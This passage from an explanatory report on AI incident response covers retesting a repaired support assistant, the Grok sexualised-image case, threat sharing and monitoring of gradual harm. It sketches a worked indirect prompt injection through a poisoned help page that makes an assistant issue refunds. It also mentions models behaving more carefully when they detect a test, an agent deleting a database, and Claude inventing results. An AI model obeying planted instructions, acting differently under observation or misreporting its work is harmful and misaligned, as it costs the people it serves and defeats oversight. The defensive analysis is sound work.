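Reading 30,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so the retailer again needs the program that checks refund promises against the order record. If the program catches only 80% of false promises, the retailer needs 37,500 clean conversations instead of 30,000.

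A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 trials. Engineers might instead adjust the prompt and restart until they get a clean run, so the retailer should record every run, including those that failed. If the true failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000, each run of 30,000 trials has a 5% chance of being clean by luck, and ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one clean run.

### Why a clean test can mislead

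Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose staff send each of 100 questions 300 times and see no failures. If each question either always triggers the fault or never does, the 30,000 runs count as only 100 trials, and staff can rule out only failure rates above 3%.

Test questions may also differ from real ones. Suppose 2% of real conversations but none of the test questions are about gifts, and the assistant makes a false promise in 1 of every 100 gift conversations. The overall rate of false promises is then 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, but the assistant could pass any number of these tests.

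A similar problem arises if the model detects a test from clues such as tidy wording or invented order numbers and behaves more carefully. Even a million clean trials would then measure only its behavior under test. Replaying saved conversations with realistic order data removes some of these clues. The retailer can also have the assistant draft replies to live messages while shoppers see only the staff's answers. This uses real questions, but it can't test a long conversation properly, because the shopper's next message responds to the staff member's answer rather than the assistant's draft.

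### Returning in stages

The remaining evidence has to come from live service, where failures affect real people. The retailer can limit the damage by giving the assistant a small, random share of conversations and having staff handle returns questions in the rest. If the retailer chose only night-time chats or loyal customers, the early results might not apply to everyone else.

| Share of conversations | Days | Total so far | If there are no false promises, the rate is probably below |
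|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 25% | 7 | 10,250 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 100% | 4 | 30,250 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the repair did nothing, a full return to service would cause about ten false promises on the first day. At a 5% share, the retailer should expect one every two days and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within the six days.

The retailer should write its stopping rule before the assistant's return begins. During the 5% stage, staff take back all returns questions after a single false promise. That rule would be too strict for the later stages, because even an assistant that fails only once in 50,000 conversations has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 30,250. After the 5% stage, the retailer could allow one false promise if it extends the count to 47,400 conversations, which takes three or four more days. Allowing one lowers the confidence from 95% to about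 93%. A leaked address should stop the assistant's return at any stage, and the engineer on duty should be able to stop it without asking anyone.

A staged return catches only the failures that somebody measures, as OpenAI's small trial of its flattering update showed.

### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X let users edit photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok, and many used it to undress real people in pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children (cited in Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*).

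On 9 January 2026, Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that payment details would not reliably identify abusers, because people can give false information and use temporary payment methods. According to DW, X announced on 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and had begun blocking some image generation by location.

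The repair did not block every way of using Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that the repair covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok Assistant on X, and that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the next morning. According to LBC, Guardian reporters found that another tool, Grok Imagine, still undressed women in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that most of the Grok content it examined from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence that the repair failed, because Grok had a mode for adult content and the new restrictions concerned real people.

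Nine Reuters journalists tested Grok more directly with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, often after the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so a much lower rate was achievable.

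The success rate of Reuters' prompts fell from 82% to 67%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in ten. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything, and xAI didn't answer its detailed questions. Nelson and colleagues recommend that public updates explain the steps taken to recover and prevent a recurrence. Such an update from xAI would have helped outsiders interpret the 67% result. The restrictions had some effect, since Grok's public account no longer produced images in such large numbers.

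A court in Amsterdam ruled most directly on whether the repair worked. Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online abuse, sued xAI and X, whose lawyers said that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January. On 9 March, the companies categorically denied that Grok could still make sexual deepfakes. The same day, Offlimits used it to make a sexualised video of a real person from one photograph. On 26 March, the court found reasonable doubt that the measures were adequate. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked.

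The court also noticed that xAI argued both that making child abuse material was now impossible and that nobody could technically give a 100% guarantee. A single video could disprove the claim of impossibility, whereas the court could have assessed a measured failure rate. But even a low rate may be unacceptable at this scale. If people had made 3 million requests and Grok had wrongly complied with 1 in 10,000, it would have produced 300 images in 11 days. The rule of 3/*n* is also less reassuring here than for refunds, because a person who wants such an image can keep rewording the request until one version works.

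### Who could close the Grok incident

X could decide when to stop repairing Grok, but several other bodies decided for themselves when to end their own responses. Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after the January announcement. The UK's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), called the measures "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had opened on 12 January.

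Ofcom could not close the whole matter either. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left X as the subject of its case. It then announced an audit in which its own researchers would test X and Grok, so it would not have to rely on the companies' tests.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October. By then, Ofcom had set aside the part of the investigation about protecting children from pornography, after X corrected a fault that let some unverified accounts see age-restricted material. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It made no findings on that part and may return to it.

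In the Netherlands, a ruling required xAI and X to confirm to Offlimits in writing how they had complied, or face penalties of €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ruling bars Grok's undressing function worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. If X's reports omitted the system that failed, it is hard to see how the company could have been managing the risks that remained.

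### Closure criteria for the support assistant

The retailer could close the incident over false refund promises when it meets six conditions:

1. The false promises have stopped on the website and in the app, and the staged return has reached its target.
2. Every shopper whom staff could identify has received the promised refund, compensation for costs such as postage, or a reasoned refusal with a way to appeal.
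3. Shoppers whom staff couldn't identify can still make a claim until a published date.
4. The retailer has filed any reports the law requires, and has recorded the provider's answer or its failure to give one.
5. Each remaining risk has a named owner and a review date.
6. The after-action report is complete, and each repair it recommends has an owner and a deadline.

Suppose staff trace 940 of an estimated 1,000 affected shoppers. If the average promise was worth $50, the retailer can set aside about $3,000 for the other 60 and let the head of customer service handle late claims. The payments manager could own the risk that a crafted message will trigger refunds and review the refund limit whenever the provider updates the model. "The security team" would be a poor owner because no particular person would have to act.

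CoSAI wants teams to track the repairs until they are finished. The retailer can close the incident before then, because otherwise a minor improvement to the logs could delay closure for months. Before closing it, the retailer should finish any repair that the assistant's safe return depended on.

### Whether such incidents ever truly close

Some risk remains when an AI incident closes, so one could reasonably object that the incident never really ends. The model may still have its weakness, the provider may change it next week, and no number of clean trials brings the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/*n*, to zero. But ordinary security incidents also leave risks behind, and firms still close them. For example, the stranger who broke into the clerk's workstation may still have copies of the firm's files.

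Closing an incident ends the emergency arrangements and moves the remaining work into staff's normal jobs and budgets. If an incident stays open indefinitely, staff remain on call and gradually stop treating it as urgent. But closing it can encourage a company to stop looking for problems, so the retailer should set conditions for reopening the case, such as one confirmed false promise of the same kind or three similar complaints in a week. Where privacy law allows, it should keep the logs and the faulty fine-tuned model long enough to compare a new failure with the old one.

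The objection is more convincing when harm continues without any new failure. Even if Grok never makes another sexualised image of a real person, people can keep sharing the existing ones. X could reasonably close its work on the image tool, but the people in those images would still need a way to report copies and have them removed as long as copies circulate.

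## Sharing threat intelligence and incident information about AI

The retailer can close its own incident and still leave other shops exposed. If a crafted message made the support assistant pay 40 strange refunds, the same attack could work on other shops that rent the same model and give it a similar refund tool. A warning might help them prevent it, but the retailer has to decide whom to tell, what to include and how much legal risk to accept.

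### Sharing, reporting and response

At NIST's May 2026 workshop, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three kinds of information sharing. The table follows the Forum's slides, which NIST published as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), and adds examples from the support assistant.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
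|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn together and prevent incidents | Let an authority oversee what is happening | Contain and repair one incident |
| Timing | Continuous | Afterwards, within a set period | As soon as somebody identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | Usually from company to authority | Among the people dealing with it |
| Example | The retailer describes the attack to other shops | It notifies a regulator about a leaked address | It asks the payment company to stop pending refunds |

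Confusing messages sent as part of an incident response with formal reports can cause delays. OpenAI's message to the owner of the Medicare portal was part of the response, but OpenAI held it back as though it were a formal report that had to be complete.

The Forum warns against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If an engineer's call to another shop started a legal deadline, the retailer's lawyers would soon tell engineers not to call. The Forum also opposes reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This objection is reasonable for a full account but not for a two-line first notice. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to meet the deadlines.

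Its own channels carry information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. It takes no part in mandatory reporting. The retailer isn't a large AI developer, so it benefits only if its provider acts on information from these channels.

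### What is worth sharing

For the refund attack, the retailer could share:

- **Indicators of compromise**, such as the internet addresses and accounts behind the 40 requests.
- **The technique**, for example that the attacker hid an instruction in a help page.
- **The prompt pattern**, meaning the wording of the instruction and its common variations.
- **Affected versions** of the model, the fine-tune and the software that connects the refund tool.
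- **Mitigations that worked**, with the test results. "The order-number check stopped all 300 replayed attacks" is more useful than "we added safeguards".

The prompt is a weaker indicator than a file signature, which is usually a hash of a malicious file. Another firm that finds a file with the same hash almost certainly has the same malware. An attacker can avoid a match by changing one byte of the file, so signatures miss new versions but rarely flag harmless files.

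Detecting attacks by matching prompts involves a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. An attacker can easily avoid an exact match, since a message with ten phrases that each have three equally good wordings has 59,049 versions. A looser match catches more of these versions but also flags messages from ordinary shoppers. Because attacks are so rare, most of its alerts would probably be false, as they were for the retailer's monitor.

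A match with a shared prompt also doesn't show that the attack worked, because the same text may succeed against one model and fail against another. And sharing a working prompt gives criminals an attack they can use, which sharing a hash does not. The retailer would often do better to share what the attack made the assistant do, because that stays the same however the prompt is reworded. For example, the assistant might have called the refund tool without an order number just after reading a seller's page.

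### Coding the refund attack in MITRE ATLAS

Recipients can compare descriptions of attacks more easily if everybody uses the same terms. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. Both catalogues group the techniques attackers use under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage. Each ATLAS case study lists the techniques used in one attack, in order.

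Suppose an outside seller planted the instruction. A handler could code the attack like this:

| What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The seller chats with the assistant to learn how it handles returns | AI model access | AI-enabled product or service |
| The seller writes a page that returns questions will retrieve, with a hidden instruction | Resource development | Retrieval content crafting |
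| The seller uploads it to the help documents | Persistence | RAG poisoning (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of a retrieval store) |
| The assistant retrieves the page and follows the instruction | Execution | Indirect prompt injection |
| The assistant calls the refund tool, which the seller could not use directly | Privilege escalation | AI agent tool invocation |
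| The shop pays 40 refunds | Impact | Financial harm |

Another shop can use the list to find the easiest place to stop the attack, perhaps by approving sellers' pages before the assistant reads them. Coding the incident also exposes gaps in the evidence. If the handler has no log of the seller's early chats, the first row should be marked as a guess. Some rows depend on judgement, since the tool call could equally count as execution.

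MITRE's case studies include demonstrations by researchers as well as real attacks, so the number of entries for a technique doesn't reliably show how often criminals use it. In October 2024, MITRE also began an incident-sharing programme with several companies. An organisation submits an incident, MITRE removes identifying details, and vetted members receive the result. This suits a retailer that wants to warn others without publicity.

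ATLAS is of little use for describing incidents that have no attacker. It includes hallucination as something an attacker can exploit, for instance by publishing malicious software under a package name that a model tends to invent. But when the support assistant invents a refund policy unprompted, there is no attacker's goal to record as the tactic. The same is true of OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, or an agent that deletes a database while tidying up. The codes also don't record scale, so an incident with 40 refunds is coded the same way as one with 40,000.

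### CISA's playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on 14 January 2025, explains how to voluntarily share information about AI threats and incidents with the US government. CISA developed it through two exercises in 2024, one at a Microsoft office in June and one at the headquarters of the AI company Scale AI in September. In the September exercise, participants worked through an incident in financial services and helped refine a draft of the playbook.

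The playbook is mainly for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments, though anyone can email a report. Its checklist has nine headings:

1. a description of the incident or vulnerability, and how confident the sender is;
2. how somebody first detected it, with any indicators of compromise;
3. weaknesses in systems and networks;
4. the AI system affected, including the model's name and version;
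5. the victims, with an estimate of how many users it directly affected;
6. wider effects, such as those on suppliers;
7. mitigations, such as a rollback;
8. the attacker's identity and techniques, coded in ATT&CK and ATLAS where possible;
9. technical data, including the hostile prompt and the response that shows it worked.

CISA asks for the prompt and response together, which is sensible because the recipient can then see what a successful attack looks like. It also asks for a list of the outside systems the model could reach, which would have been the most useful entry in the Salesloft Drift case. Other items, such as odd changes to the Windows registry, come from ordinary malware reports and would be blank for most chatbot incidents. CISA welcomes incomplete reports and wants them "early and often".

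CISA then checks the report, removes identifying details, and adds what it knows from elsewhere. It may notify victims, share ways to detect the attack, or help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. The sender can limit who receives the information by marking it under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for whom recipients may share it with.

It is uncertain how well CISA can do this now. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, more than a thousand staff have left the agency, including many of its experts in areas such as AI security. Nick Andersen, now its acting director, has insisted that the agency is ready for its AI security work.

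The playbook excludes risks to life, health, property and the environment, as well as fairness and ethics. This fits CISA's definition of an incident, which covers only security, but it means the retailer has no information to share under the playbook about false promises the assistant made by chance.

### A law on short extensions

The legal protections described in the playbook come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares information in the required way keeps any legal privilege over it and its rights in proprietary material. The public can't obtain the information through freedom of information requests, and regulators can't use it for enforcement. The law also protects companies from liability for sharing through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security.

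These protections cover only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The seller's hidden instruction probably qualifies as an indicator and the order-number check as a defensive measure. The number of shoppers who lost money might be neither, although CISA's checklist includes it. The retailer's lawyers would therefore want to read a completed checklist before anyone sent it, which would delay a report that CISA wants early.

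The law was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protections to 2035. Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up renewal. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

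Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the House introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would extend the law again. The law has lapsed a handful of times in two years. A company can't rely on protections that may be missing during an incident, so the retailer's lawyers should decide now what staff may share if the law has lapsed.

### The AI-ISAC and related bodies

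An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a body through which an industry exchanges threat information. Banks, hospitals and water companies have their own. In July 2025, the US AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first for a technology rather than a sector. The plan assigned this to the Department of Homeland Security, with help from the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber director.

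Seven months later, the AI-ISAC still existed only as a draft memo. At an event on 3 February 2026, Andersen told reporters that there was no timetable and that officials were considering several options, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't later create a parallel group. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he was also wary of duplicating what private groups already do. It is unclear whether the centre has opened since.

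A private body already uses the name "AI-ISAC". EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the body, which is hosted by an association of information-sharing groups in Florida. *New Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) Launches*, an undated release carried by Kalkine Media, announces the same body and cites an earlier presidential order on trustworthy AI. A retailer searching for the AI-ISAC in a hurry could easily send its report to this body, believing it had told the government.

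The government has set up two related bodies, but neither fills the gap. ANCHOR-CI is a group of advisory councils that CISA established in mid-2026 to replace an older partnership between the government and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists councils for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for regions, and for industries outside the traditional sectors. The last type could suit AI companies. But the charter omits the liability protections that members of the older partnership had, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Executives had relied on those protections to discuss incidents as a group without fear of competition law or regulators.

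In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, under an executive order of 2 June. AI systems now find such flaws in large numbers, and Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that AI developers and providers of essential services will share their findings to avoid duplicating work. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the administration had not specified who would run it each day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle might be the place to report a flaw in the refund tool's code, but probably not to report how a seller manipulated the assistant.

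At a meeting on 12 November, a White House task force on AI also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found CISA missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. Operators with existing contacts at CISA may not know whom else to call.

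### Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a campaign it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign.

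The table compares the public report with what a defender elsewhere would want to know.

| Useful to a defender | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Technique | The attackers posed as a security firm doing authorised tests, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless |
| Systems used | Claude Code, connected mostly to common open-source hacking tools |
| Victims | About 30 targets, described by type, with a small number of successful intrusions |
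| Response | Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations and the authorities |
| Prompts | A description, without the full text |
| Indicators of compromise | No internet addresses, domains or file hashes |

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic's report for omitting indicators of compromise. Without them, a company that feared it was among the targets had nothing to search for in its logs, and outsiders couldn't check the attribution of the attack to China. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands in total, often several per second. Published logs or timestamps might have let readers catch that error.

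File hashes would have added little, because thousands of legitimate testers run the same open-source tools. Addresses and domains would have been more useful, at least for a few weeks until the attackers changed them. The strongest reason to withhold them from the public is that publishing them might identify the victims or show the attackers how Anthropic had detected the attack. Anthropic could still have shared them privately, and may have done so with the organisations it notified.

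The report was more useful to other AI providers. A provider can look for accounts that claim to be authorised testers and then probe dozens of unrelated organisations, a pattern that no single victim could see. The report also revealed something defenders might not have guessed, which is that Claude sometimes overstated or invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output. Anthropic has since committed to giving federal officials advance access to some of its threat intelligence, according to SC Media.

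### Whether to warn others

The retailer has real reasons to stay silent. A warning may alert the seller that somebody has noticed, expose shoppers' data, or give a claimant's lawyer a written admission. People who had never thought of the attack may also learn it from the warning.

Copycat risk depends heavily on how much detail the retailer shares and with whom. Suppose 49 other shops have the same weakness, each has a 20% chance of being attacked, and an attack costs $2,000. With no warning, the expected loss is $19,600. If the retailer privately describes the technique and half the shops fix the weakness, the expected loss falls to $9,800. If it publishes the full prompt, perhaps 80% of shops fix the weakness, but copycats then attack every shop that hasn't, and the loss is $19,600, the same as with no warning.

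Given these numbers, the retailer would do better to tell the provider and the exposed shops first, and publish the technique once most shops have had time to add the order-number check. If attackers already had the prompt, secrecy would protect nobody, and the retailer should publish quickly.

In every version of this example, the savings go to other shops while the retailer bears the legal risk and the embarrassment. This is the best argument for the protections in the 2015 law and for programmes such as MITRE's that remove the sender's name. The argument is stronger for malfunctions, because the company's own product is at fault and there is rarely a criminal to blame. But the law protects only information about threats and defences. If the retailer discovers that its rented model invents refund policies whenever a shopper mentions a gift, it can tell its provider or submit the case to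 the public AI Incident Database, but the law would not protect it in either case.

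## Whether a lifecycle of separate phases fits gradual and diffuse harm

The retailer could warn other shops about the refund attack because it knew roughly when the attack began, how it worked and what stopped it. It would have had much less to tell them if the support assistant had become a little worse over a year.

### Gradual, diffuse and delayed failure

A failure is gradual if performance worsens slowly instead of suddenly. For example, the retailer changes its products every season, and each change leaves a few more help documents out of date. Complaints about the assistant rise from 50 a day to 55, but no single day looks unusual.

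A diffuse failure does a small amount of harm to many people. If a shop's AI assistant never mentions that the shop pays for return postage, 100,000 shoppers might each spend $4 on it. They lose $400,000 in total, but most will never know and hardly any will complain.

In a delayed failure, the harm appears long after the output. Suppose the assistant tells a shopper that a washing machine has a three-year guarantee when the guarantee lasts only two. She discovers the mistake when the machine breaks in month 30, two years after the retailer deleted the conversation. Delays also occur in more serious cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 media-reported cases in which chatbot users' mental health deteriorated. Some deteriorated after less than 48 hours of use, others after weeks or months.

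Public records are a poor guide to how common gradual and diffuse AI failures are. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news reports overrepresent sudden, dramatic events relative to chronic or diffuse ones.

### The argument against the lifecycle

One could argue that these failures need something other than incident response:

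1. To pass through the lifecycle, an incident needs a start, a boundary around what it affected, a cause that responders can remove, and an end.
2. Some AI failures lack at least one of these.
3. The lifecycle therefore doesn't fit those failures.

Some AI failures have no clear start. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and notes that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. But security teams often work without a start date too, as with the theft of Gainsight's tokens, and they only need a date early enough to begin searching from. Nelson and colleagues treat long, complex incidents as normal.

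Statistics can sometimes date a gradual change afterwards. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 deepfake incidents. Reports surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, the researchers placed the change in March 2022. They measured availability roughly, by how many people had starred the software on GitHub. They also had data up to September 2025, and nobody could have dated the change so confidently at the time.

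Deciding which cases belong to the incident is a bigger problem. The victims of the Drift theft were hard to count, but each company had either lost data or not. When complaints rise from 50 a day to 55, the retailer may be sure that something is causing five extra complaints but not know which five. Staff can find them by reading the complaints if all five mention guarantees, but if they look like the other 50, the retailer can't compensate only the people the fault harmed.

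Causes can be hard to remove because they lie partly outside the AI system. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use interact with traits of the chatbot, such as flattery and invented facts, to produce delusional thinking. A company can't remove the vulnerability, but it can reduce the flattery, which might be enough to prevent the harm. Similarly, a firm that can't stop its users' passwords from being stolen can add a second login step.

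The argument is stronger for deepfakes. People had copied the software thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and nobody can withdraw those copies. Abraham and colleagues found that their measure of risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after later international declarations and laws. A platform can therefore contain the problem on its own service, but eradicating it is not feasible.

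An individual incident can end even when the wider problem continues, as happens with phishing. Revision 3 also made improvement continuous, so responders can apply lessons before an incident ends. That helps less when the harm has a permanent background level. Some of a chatbot's users will be in distress every week, whatever the company does, so the only possible end is a rate that somebody has agreed to accept.

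The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one stated. A rough start date and an estimated boundary are enough for most responses. The lifecycle fits badly where harm never falls to zero and nobody can separate the cases a product caused from those that would have happened anyway. In such situations, the organisation first needs a way to tell that the level of harm has changed.

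### Detecting five extra complaints a day

Suppose complaints about the assistant average 50 a day and vary at random, typically by about seven in either direction. The retailer sets an alarm for any day with 75 or more. When nothing is wrong, the alarm sounds about once in 1,700 days. But if the average rises to 55, the alarm sounds only about once in 170 days, so the retailer could easily take half a year to notice the increase.

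A cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, uses the same counts much more efficiently by adding up small excesses:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 52.5)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of complaints on day *t*, and *S*ₜ is the running total, which starts at zero. Each day, the retailer adds the new count and subtracts 52.5, recording zero if the result is negative. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 50.

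The total is 5.5 after 58 complaints on the first day. It falls to 2 after 49 complaints on the second day, then rises to 14 after 57 and 60 on the next two. A very quiet day would return it to zero but no lower, so a good month cannot hide a later decline.

The value 52.5 is halfway between the normal average, 50, and the average the retailer wants to detect, 55. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that using the halfway value detects a rise of the chosen size faster than using any other value with the same false alarm rate. For counts, *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, which here gives 5 / ln(55/50), or 52.46.

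While complaints average 50 a day, the total tends to fall by 2.5 a day and keeps returning to zero. After the average rises to 55, the total tends to climb by 2.5 a day and reaches the alarm threshold of 50 in about 20 days, by which time the retailer has received about 100 extra complaints. If the daily counts are random and independent, a false alarm occurs about once every 1,300 days. Lowering the threshold to 30 would cut the detection time to about 12 days, but false alarms would occur about once every 160 days.

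The last day the total was zero is also a rough date for when the change began, so handlers know where to look in the release records.

These figures depend on knowing the normal average. If the retailer estimates it from 50 days of complaints, the estimate is typically wrong by about one complaint a day. If the true average is 51, false alarms come about every 300 days instead of every 1,300. Heidema and colleagues cite a recommendation to use at least 200 observations, and show that even this can be too few when counts are very small. False alarms are also more frequent because real complaints arrive in clusters, for instance after a late delivery to a whole town.

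The retailer should not recalculate the baseline average every month. If daily complaints rose by one each month, each new baseline would include the latest increase, and the alarm might not go off for years.

The retailer also has to allow for growth in the number of conversations. The assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day, so 50 complaints is 1% of them. If it handled 5,500, the retailer should expect 55 complaints even if the assistant had not changed. Comparing each day's complaints with 1% of that day's conversations would avoid a false alarm.

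### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

Complaints are at least a direct sign of dissatisfaction. It is much harder to interpret signs of mental illness in conversations with a chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how often such signs appear:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
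|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, explicit signs only | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small shares represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the figures at about 560,000 people a week for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for suicidal planning. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

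OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, consulting outside clinicians on the definitions, and using a system to flag matching conversations. It acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, the same difficulty the retailer had with its monitor. OpenAI published no error rates. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05%), those false alarms would account for most of the figure for psychosis and mania, unless OpenAI had corrected for them. The company calls the numbers initial and warns that later ones may not be comparable.

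The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People who are already ill may turn to a chatbot, the chatbot may make them worse, or both. Separating these explanations requires a comparison, such as the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomised trial on chatbot use and well-being that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Randomised trials provide good evidence about common effects, such as loneliness, but are impractical for rare emergencies, because at a rate of 0.07% we would expect fewer than one case among 1,000 participants.

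Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at a US medical centre and found 28, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. In 18 of them, the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms, and in only three did it seem to set off new ones in a previously healthy person. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbot use was also growing then, and the researchers say their design can't establish causation. They note that their 0.013% is close to OpenAI's 0.01% of messages, but the similarity is weak support for either figure because one is a share of patients over more than three years and the other is a share of messages. The study's count also leaves out cases that doctors missed because they never asked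 about chatbots.

### What a response could contain or restore

OpenAI can contain bad answers to people in distress, though not the distress itself. Much of its response served to contain those answers. The company moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, added links to crisis lines, and retrained its default model. It estimates that answers falling short of its standards became 65% less frequent in conversations about self-harm and about psychosis or mania, and 80% less frequent in those about emotional reliance.

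Those percentages don't show how many bad answers remain. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Recovery here means bringing answers up to an agreed standard, perhaps for the first time, because there is no earlier state to restore. Every widely used version of ChatGPT has had users in distress.

OpenAI would need about 1,000 full-time reviewers to respond individually to 1.2 million users a week, at two minutes per user. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the company gave this kind of work to a tiny group that couldn't keep up.

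Total harm can also rise while chatbots' answers improve. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that people in the US had 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million (60%) of the 2024 conversations and 4 million (33%) of the 2025 conversations. Both counts of these failures are probably too high, because the researchers based their error rates on OpenAI's results for deliberately difficult test conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that such rates don't represent ordinary use. Even so, use could plausibly have grown faster than the answers improved.

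### Disease surveillance and drug safety

Health authorities routinely deal with permanent background harm, mainly through disease surveillance and drug-safety monitoring. They track how often an illness occurs in a population and look for side effects of medicines already on sale.

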